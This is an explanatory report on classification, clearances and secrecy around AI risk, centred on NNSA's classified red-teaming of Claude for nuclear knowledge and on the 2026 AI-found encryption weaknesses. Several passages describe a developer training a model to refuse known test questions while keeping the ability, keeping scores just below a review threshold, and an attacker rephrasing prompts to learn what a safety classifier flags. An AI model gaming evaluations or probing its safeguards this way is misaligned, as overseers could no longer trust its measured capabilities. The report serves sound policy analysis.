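# Classification, security clearances and secrecy in AI risk policy

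## How classification and security clearances work

A government classifies information by marking it as harmful to national security if disclosed and limiting access to people it has authorised. A security clearance is the government's official finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Governments built these systems to protect information about weapons, codes and espionage. Since 2024 the US government has also run some of its tests of powerful AI models under these systems, so secrecy rules now determine who may read and check the results.

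In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had already released to customers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment. Anthropic later said that, after a year of testing, NNSA gave it a list of warning signs that mark a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and build a filter from it, but kept other information classified. An engineer without a clearance could not lawfully read that information,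 even where it concerned the company's own model.

Several other bodies test models or depend on the results. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the web page of its parent institute, NIST, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) used that name in an October press release. The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, has a key role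 in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the leading American models, and most of their employees hold no clearance.

### Who may classify, and on what grounds

American presidents have set most of the rules on official secrecy by executive order, while Congress has legislated on particular aspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. For example, a 1994 provision of the U.S. Code, *Procedures* (2014), requires the president to set procedures for access to classified information that bind the whole executive branch. The main order on classification is the Obama administration's *Executive Order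 13526* (2009). Klein (2024) reports in *AI and Declassification* that the Biden administration planned to publish revisions by the end of 2024. However, no new order appears to have replaced the 2009 one.

Under the 2009 order, an official may classify a piece of information for the first time only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority". The president and vice-president hold it, as do the agency heads whom the president designates and the officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
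- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which range from military plans and intelligence methods to foreign relations.
- The official concludes that one could reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The result of an AI test could fall under at least three of the eight categories: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The condition about ownership and control limits the government more than the categories do. NNSA can classify what its own staff write down about Claude, but a company's private research on its own model is generally outside the order, though nuclear weapons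 information falls under a separate, stricter law. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The order sets three levels of classification based on the expected harm. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official judges whether damage would be serious or exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt, the official must choose the lower level or not classify the information at all. Agencies can add further restrictions through special access programmes, which limit unusually vulnerable information to a small group.

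An official who classifies a document should name a date or event after which it will be declassified. If the official names neither, the document stays classified for ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, which can run to 50 or 75 years. The identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. These periods are very long for AI, since even the ten-year default is longer than large language models have been on sale.

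Far more people can mark documents as classified than can make an original classification decision. Anyone who summarises or quotes classified material, or who follows a classification guide (an agency's written list of what to protect on a subject), applies "derivative" markings and needs no original authority. For example, an evaluator who copies a Secret test question into a report must mark that passage Secret. The new document carries the longest classification period of any of its sources. If only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs authors to put that part in a separate annex whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

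Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate facts do not show. This could matter a lot for language models, which are good at assembling scattered public material. A set of answers from a model might qualify even if every answer came from open textbooks.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

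### How a person gets access

A person can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a company doing classified work for one, sponsors them. Under the Obama administration's order, agencies must establish that the person needs access before the clearance procedure begins. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the candidate. An adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether the person is eligible.

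The government has been replacing periodic reinvestigations of clearance holders with "continuous vetting", which relies on regular automated searches of law enforcement and other records. Aftergood (2021) reported in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* that agencies had enrolled more than two million people by January 2021, nearly half of everyone with a clearance. People can contest the refusal or revocation of a clearance. The Defense Department's hearings office, which holds hearings before administrative judges with witnesses and cross-examination, carried out 3,248 legal reviews of clearance cases in 2020.

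Before seeing classified information, an eligible person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which still binds them after they leave the job, and must have a need to know. Under the order, this means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A cleared physicist who only wants to check a colleague's result does not meet that test. Agencies may waive the need to know for historical researchers, former presidents and vice-presidents, and some former senior appointees, but the order has no matching waiver for scientific reviewers.

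Rules also limit where people can read classified information. Nobody may take it off official premises without authorisation, and the most sensitive intelligence stays in specially built rooms that visitors enter without their phones. To test an AI model against classified material, an agency must therefore run the model on computers approved for that material.

Aftergood reports that 4,243,937 people held security clearances in fiscal year 2019, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. About two-thirds of them had actually received access to classified information. The need-to-know requirement limits any particular secret to a few of them. Under the one emergency exception, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, to meet an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. An agency could use this exception to warn a company's uncleared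 engineers about an urgent danger in their model, and the information would remain classified afterwards.

### Four other kinds of secrecy

Much of what outsiders cannot read about AI models is not classified. A closed-door evaluation is any test of a model in which the testers withhold their methods or results from the public. They may do so under one of four forms of secrecy less strict than classification.

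Controlled unclassified information, such as some law enforcement files and some technical data, is unclassified government information that agencies may share only under set rules. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to protect, such as the numerical weights of a trained model. Contractual confidentiality is a promise between particular parties, such as a developer and an outside tester, to keep information secret. Information may also stay secret simply because its holder decides not to publish it.

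| Form of secrecy | Who imposes it | What a breach costs | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An official with classification authority | Discipline, loss of clearance or job; for some disclosures, prison | The official who classified it, a successor or supervisor, or an official with delegated authority |
| Controlled unclassified information | A federal agency, on the basis of a law, regulation or government-wide policy | Discipline for employees, lost contracts for companies; criminal penalties only where a particular law provides them | The agency that applied the label |
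| Trade secret | The company that owns it | Damages and court orders; prison for deliberate theft | The company |
| Contractual confidentiality | The parties to the agreement | A lawsuit, and usually the end of the working relationship | The party whom the promise protects |
| Decision not to publish | The author or the author's employer | No legal penalty in itself | The author or the employer |

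These forms also differ in what happens once the information gets out by another route. A competitor who works out a trade secret independently may use and publish it, and a secret that becomes common knowledge loses its legal protection. A contract binds only those who signed it. Classified information does not automatically lose its status when someone leaks it, so a cleared employee may still have to treat it as secret after newspapers have published it.

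Several forms of secrecy can apply to the same test. In the NNSA work, the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the filter on invented conversations. A declassified result would not necessarily become public, because a company could still keep the details as a trade secret. Similarly, CAISI's evaluations of American companies' models are unclassified, but the voluntary agreements they rest on can include a promise of confidentiality.

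### Overclassification

Officials overclassify when they mark information that does not meet the standard, or mark it at too high a level or for too long. On paper, an official who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classifies information in violation of the Obama administration's order faces the same administrative penalties as one who leaks classified information, from a reprimand to dismissal. Officials must take regular training in avoiding overclassification. Cleared readers who think a marking is wrong are supposed to challenge it. The order protects them from retribution and lets them appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

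In practice, an official risks much more by releasing information than by withholding it. If a release causes harm, the damage may be obvious, investigators can trace it to the official, and the official may be prosecuted. If the official withholds something harmless, hardly anyone will find out, because the people with most reason to object cannot read it. The rule that significant doubt counts against classification creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. For someone applying derivative markings, copying the old marking is also easier than questioning it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, whom Klein quotes, described the resulting habit among junior staff as "stamp, stamp, stamp".

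Secrecy can also benefit the people who impose it. A commission under Moynihan warned in 1997 that some officials, "welcoming insulation from outside scrutiny", would keep more secret than the law allows. Aftergood found a small example in a government report on clearances. The intelligence director's office had blacked out figures such as the split between government employees and contractors, claiming that they would expose intelligence sources and methods. The office released those numbers in October 2021 after Aftergood appealed, though he allowed that the redaction might have been a simple mistake.

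Complaints about how much the government classifies are nearly as old as the modern classification system. Klein recounts that a Defense Department commission called the system "overloaded" in 1956. In 2023 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said that classified information "whether properly or not, has increased significantly over the last 50 years" and that overclassification undermines public trust in government. The volume of classified material has kept rising at the Pentagon, where officials introduced a new system to manage it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

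The growth in classified records is weaker evidence of overclassification than it looks, because the government produces more records of every kind. The Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital information, compared with 4 in the Clinton library. Haines left open how much of the increase is error by saying "whether properly or not." The volume does show a problem with declassification, because agencies often lack the staff to review documents as they reach 25 years. The State Department now uses an AI tool to help, which had reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables by 2024.

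Klein, who used to chair the federal privacy and civil liberties board, also says some caution may be justified because foreign intelligence services can use language models to guess redacted words or find patterns across thousands of released documents. A page that is safe to publish today may reveal more as models improve. Klein wants agencies to test documents against such models before releasing them. Although this risk could give officials grounds for withholding almost anything, he calls a drastic cut in disclosure "deeply misguided" because it would damage public trust.

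## Which information about AI risks is dangerous to publish

Officials need a way to distinguish information that is dangerous to publish from information that is merely sensitive. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this danger, "information hazard", meaning a risk of harm from spreading true information, often because it enables someone to do harm.

Bostrom divided information hazards into types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to known facts whose importance attackers had missed.

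### The argument for withholding

Calling something an information hazard does not show that anyone should keep it secret. Nearly every fact about a weakness could help somebody do harm, and most could also help somebody prevent it. The case for withholding a particular piece of information needs four premises:

1. The information would materially help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not soon get it in another way.
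3. Secrecy would keep it from the attacker.
4. The defenders who need it would still receive it.

Information is little help to an attacker who mainly lacks something else, such as someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works but has no plutonium. Secrecy achieves little if the attacker can find the information in a textbook, get it from another company's model or work it out in a few weeks. Even when the information exists in only one place, a spy may steal it, an employee may leak it, or a careful reader may guess it from an official warning. Secrecy can also keep the information from defenders, who may be too numerous to brief in private or may lack the necessary clearances.

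Delaying publication of a flaw protects people only if defenders can use the delay to fix it, a condition people tend to overlook. Suppose defenders need six months to fix a flaw once they learn of it. If an agency tells everyone today, attackers have six months to exploit the flaw. If it tells everyone a year from now, attackers still have six months, and longer if they find the flaw before the announcement.

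### Sorting the information by kind

The four premises give very different results for different kinds of information about AI.

| Information | Help to an attacker | Other ways to get it | Can secrecy hold? | Defenders who need it | Case for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge elicited from a model | Large, if it fills a real gap | Few, for the hardest steps | Yes, while few people have it | The developer and a few agencies | Strong |
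| Working exploits | Large | Attackers may find the same flaw | For weeks or months | Whoever maintains the software | Strong until a fix is out |
| Model weights | Large | Comparable models that others publish | Only with very good security | Few outside the developer | Strong |
| Test questions | Usually small | Varies | Until a tester sends them to a company's computers | Other testers | Strong, mostly for a different reason |
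| Training methods | Large for a rival developer, small for a criminal | Rediscovery, or hiring staff | Poorly | Safety researchers elsewhere | Mixed |
| The threshold that triggers a review | Small | Guesswork from past decisions | Probably | Every developer near it | Weak to mixed |
| A model's score | Small | Trying the model after release | Mostly before release | Customers, researchers, other governments | Weak |
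| The existence and outcome of a review | Almost none | Leaks | Poorly | The public and its representatives | Weakest |

Weapons knowledge is the clearest case for secrecy, as in the US government's tests of what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. A transcript in which a model correctly explains a difficult step in making a weapon is itself a set of instructions. Only a few people need to read it to improve the model's safeguards. The case for secrecy is weaker if the model only repeated information available in any library, although a clear summary of scattered sources can still save an attacker time.

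An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The people who maintain the software need the details at once, and everyone else can usually wait until the flaw is fixed. A model's weights need protection for longer, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Protecting the weights is pointless if the developer has already published them.

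Training methods are harder to judge because the danger of publishing them depends on who reads them. A criminal who reads about a better way to train a model cannot afford the computers to try it, but a rival company or government can.

An attacker can learn very little about how to carry out an attack from the remaining kinds of information. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to decide which models the government reviews. Knowing the threshold would not help a hacker break into a hospital, though it could help a developer keep a model's measured score just below it. A high score might draw criminals to the most useful model (an attention hazard), but they can also find that model by trying the ones on sale. If the model is unreleased, spies might also use the score to choose which company to steal from.

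An agency can announce that it has reviewed a model and stopped its release without giving anyone a method of attack. The reason for the decision might reveal a new kind of attack, but the agency can withhold it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its motive for keeping this quiet is not entirely clear.

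### Secret test questions

Testers also have reason to hide their questions from developers. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the score then measures memory rather than ability. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer might instead train the model to refuse those particular questions, leaving the ability in place.

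Economic theory gives some support to keeping test details secret. Truong and colleagues draw on a model by Braverman and Garg in which people can pay to change how they look to an evaluator. The evaluator does best by making the result partly random, and a hidden, changing set of questions makes the result partly random for a developer. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer hides which of two sets of weights will decide a worker's reward, so the worker has to spread effort over every task. This can beat the best open scheme when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks suit them. Openness works better under other assumptions, particularly if people respond to a known test by improving rather than by gaming it.

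The argument justifies hiding much less than a whole evaluation. Truong and colleagues would keep a test's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) private and publish its design, meaning the ability the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, already works roughly like this. The College Board guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly withheld the images in its face recognition tests, often even after a test was over, while publishing detailed reports of the results. By contrast, the company Scale AI hides the datasets and many specifics of the design behind its SEAL rankings, so readers have to trust the company.

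Test questions are harder to keep private with AI models than with students. A tester has to send every question to the model, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions even if they stay secret from the public. The developer is also the company with the most reason to learn them. An agency can avoid this by running the model on its own machines.

The split is also less clear for dangerous abilities. Publishing exactly what a bioweapons test measures could show where would-be attackers usually get stuck. Testers could publish a coarser description and give the full one to a wider group of reviewers. Truong and colleagues would also keep scoring thresholds private, which lends some support to keeping the threshold for government review secret. But that threshold is also a rule for developers, and people can normally read the rules they are asked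 to follow.

### Security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have argued about withholding information for much longer than AI researchers have. They use the term "security by obscurity", usually as an insult, for protecting a system by hiding how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals the system, so its users should have to protect only the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later expressed the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used."

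Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out the design. They object to relying on secrecy because an attacker can still find a hidden flaw, the owner may feel safer than they are, and other designers cannot learn from a mistake that nobody publishes. However, the security expert Bruce Schneier, whom they cite, has pointed out that open code becomes safer only if people study it and the developers fix the bugs promptly.

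Most of the field has settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after giving the maker time to fix it. This assumes the flaw can be fixed. An AI company can strengthen its safeguards, but nobody can fix the weaknesses in the human immune system that a biological weapon exploits. The method therefore doesn't suit weapons knowledge, because there is no fix to determine when the delay should end.

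Flaws in cryptography fall in between. Engineers can replace a weak algorithm, but replacing it everywhere takes years.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Browsers, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret key. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The RSA algorithm, developed in the 1970s, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 NIST released its first standards for "post-quantum" algorithms, which should resist such a machine.

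In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that do not seem to require a quantum computer to exploit. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, but names no source for the request and says it is unclear whether all of them complied. These conversations had been going on in private since the summer.

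The public had only hints. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which put working systems at risk. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. Rumours spread in late November. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Zvi says he thinks many of them came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly holding back "one or more bombshells".

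On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. It said in a press release, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not say which systems. On the same day the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance.

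Outside experts had to work out the rest from the advisory's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA wanted operators to list any use of the common 256-bit elliptic curves, but not of RSA or a larger curve called P-384. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do.

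OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not mention a request to pause. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay lasted.

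#### Testing the case for secrecy

The case for withholding the method of attack is strong, because the method would help any government that has been recording encrypted traffic and can pay for the computing. The main doubt is how long it would stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third developer could too, and they conceded in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, expects Chinese models to match such results within months to a year. A few months of secrecy would still be worthwhile if defenders could use the time.

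Most defenders could not, because they did not know that anything had changed. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, received a briefing, but its chief executive said on 2 December that he could not share all the details. Soghoian understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms.

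The argument for hiding the method is stronger than the argument for hiding which algorithms it affects. A sentence such as "replace 256-bit curves first" would give most engineers what they need. It would also be an idea hazard, because a rival would learn where to point its own models, and this matters more now that a model can do much of the searching. But if Valsorda read the advisory correctly, the NSA revealed the target the day it published, since foreign intelligence agencies employ people who can read an advisory as closely as he did. After that, the vague wording mostly left ordinary engineers unsure what to do.

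Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues for patience. Weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the encryption that depends on it, and the November rumours frightened people before anyone had explained the difference. Another set of results from Anthropic shows how a short delay can help. On 16 November the company privately gave several outside cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Two weeks later the group published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which explained that the new attack needs vastly more computation than existing ones. This case was easier because the results gave attackers no practical help, but it suggests that a small group of outside experts can check a finding before the public has to react to it.

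#### Who gained and lost from the delay

The companies and agencies that knew about the weaknesses gained time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Ordinary users also benefited if no hostile government found the weaknesses in the meantime, because publishing the method in the summer would have left them exposed before they could switch.

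The delay was worst for people whose secrets must last. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when they learn how, so a message sent over a weak connection in September remains exposed even if engineers replace the algorithm in December. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years, whereas few people will care about his Amazon purchases by then. Diplomats, dissidents and journalists' sources have needs closer to the NSA's than to an online shopper's.

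Organisations that could have used the autumn to plan now have to hurry. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more and can take down important systems. The sudden, partial disclosure also unsettled markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to interpret the warnings.

The NSA may also have had a reason to stay silent, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian argues that if the agency already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them, an orderly migration could have started much earlier. Wang suspects that it did know, because in 2015 it dropped a 256-bit curve from its approved list and advised suppliers not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. This evidence is circumstantial. The agency cited quantum computers as its reason at the time, and a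 senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery "new" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

#### Whether to pause the research

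A pause goes further than secrecy because it prevents anyone from learning the result, which also leaves nothing to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' findings and use them to make progress on breaking encryption.

Several cryptographers oppose slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Blaze (2026) wrote on 30 November, before VandeHei reported the request, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers." Anthropic and OpenAI likewise say they test their models' cryptographic abilities because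 finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

These replies are stronger against pausing the search for weaknesses than against pausing work to perfect an attack. Once researchers have shown that an algorithm is unsafe, defenders know that they must replace it. Developing a faster attack may help them judge how urgent the replacement is, but it would help a thief much more. Stopping before that work gives defenders time to finish the migration if rivals are years behind. If rivals are only months behind, stopping gains little and leaves defenders unsure how much time they have.

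### The espionage argument for secrecy

The fear of Chinese theft is part of a broader argument for strict secrecy around the most advanced AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that the leading companies' lax security would let China steal the methods for building it. He wanted the companies to adopt security closer to that of a military programme, with strict vetting, isolated computers and secure rooms. He expected the government eventually to take a leading role.

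In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By 2026 the fear of theft covered specific results as well as models. After finding the encryption weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But the companies still oversee their own security, as VandeHei points out, so officials who worry about theft have reason to want stricter control.

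The argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A thief who copies them avoids the whole cost of training, and a company can keep them on a few well-guarded machines. Methods are harder to contain because an employee can remember an idea and share it elsewhere, and a rival may think of it independently. Wang even writes that "there are no maths secrets anymore". Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that even if secrecy gains only a few months, those months may be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development.

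Protecting weights and methods from spies does not require hiding everything else. A foreign government cannot rebuild a model from its test score or from an announcement that an agency delayed the model's release. Keeping the development itself secret would prevent outside scientists from checking whether the model is safe.

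## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge in classified facilities

In April 2024, NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge. Classified evaluation is most useful in this area because weapons knowledge is the clearest case for secrecy.

### Why a company cannot judge the answers alone

Someone has to compare a model's answer with the actual weapons secret to find out whether the answer reveals it, and most of Anthropic's employees are not allowed to read such secrets. Its engineers could ask Claude how to build a warhead but could not tell whether the answer was nonsense or nearly a working design. They also could not safely ask an outside physicist to review the answer, because US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it.

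Work based only on public sources can still produce classified information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A model trained on the open internet might likewise produce an answer that is illegal to distribute. A company that collected its model's best answers to use as a test could therefore end up holding nuclear secrets.

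A government expert cannot tell the company which of the model's answers are right, because a list of design questions with each answer marked right or wrong would reveal much of the weapon's design. The expert has to give the company feedback that reveals less but still helps it make the model safer.

### From secret tests to a usable filter

Anthropic worked with Amazon's cloud computing business to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA's staff then spent a year "red teaming" the models, or trying to make them give dangerous answers. In the top secret environment, the staff could ask questions that hinted at secrets.

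The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet, later added the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran until February 2025. Both models were already on sale, so customers could have found any dangerous answers before NNSA did. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

NNSA then took the most important step, turning its staff's findings into the list of warning signs that Anthropic could read. The signs separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An engineer can use the list to recognise a dangerous conversation without knowing whether the model's answers were correct.

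Anthropic's engineers used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, they used examples from NNSA to generate more than 300 invented prompts, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

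Anthropic's announcement describes the list without reproducing it, which makes sense because a spy who had the list would know what to avoid typing. The classifier could also gradually reveal the list if users can see when it flags a question, because an attacker could keep rephrasing the question until it passes and so learn which details matter. Anthropic at first used the classifier to monitor a portion of Claude's conversations, and monitoring that users cannot see reveals less than visibly blocking them.

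### The October 2024 memorandum

While the pilot was running, the White House made this kind of testing a standing government task. President Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Commerce Department's testing institute, which later became CAISI, the lead on voluntary unclassified tests of AI models before release, except those for nuclear risk, which he assigned to the Energy Department.

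The memorandum set the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, three deadlines:

- Within 120 days it was to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, in both classified and unclassified settings. This included tests that use Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons information) and secret intelligence about threats.
- Within 180 days it was to complete first evaluations of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days from when NNSA received the model at a suitable classification level. Testers were to try the model as it was and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous.
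- Within 270 days, and every year after that, it was to send the president a summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether its testing methods were good enough.

The memorandum did not order a public version of that last statement, which outside scientists would most want to read. Agencies also had to share their test results with the Commerce institute within 30 days, but subject to the rules protecting classified information, so even the institute, the government's main tester, might not see all the results. All three nuclear deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025.

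NNSA also needed computers on which it could lawfully run these tests. In June 2026 it announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon (NNSA 2026). It described the system as part of its digital modernisation, not as a place for testing models, though it might be usable for some tests.

The memorandum extended classified testing beyond nuclear weapons. It directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and called on several agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The plan had to include safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. A foreign government could make that mistake if it learned that American officials were asking an AI to design pathogens in a closed laboratory.

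The memorandum has a classified annex that covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Officials told reporters that the annex mainly concerned threats from adversaries, according to SpaceDaily. People without clearances cannot check whether it also contains instructions on testing.

### What the accuracy figure shows

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. That figure combines its results on harmful prompts, of which it caught 94.8%, and on harmless prompts, of which it flagged none. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction because it originally reversed the two kinds of error.

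Suppose, for illustration, that the headline figure meant a 4% error rate in both directions, and that 10 of every 1,000,000 conversations were dangerous. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. It would also flag 4% of the other 999,990, or about 40,000 harmless conversations, so a reviewer would have to read more than 4,000 flagged conversations for each dangerous one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when dangerous conversations are this rare, since a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the same million.

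The burden depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. These numbers are also illustrative, and assume that the classifier still catches 96% of dangerous conversations:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Flagged conversations for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 40,000 | About 4,200 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1,040 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 105 |
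| 0.01% | About 100 | About 11 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's test produced no false alarms, which would put the classifier in the bottom row, but the test was too small to show this. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, and these misses were its only errors. Since it got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would produce no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

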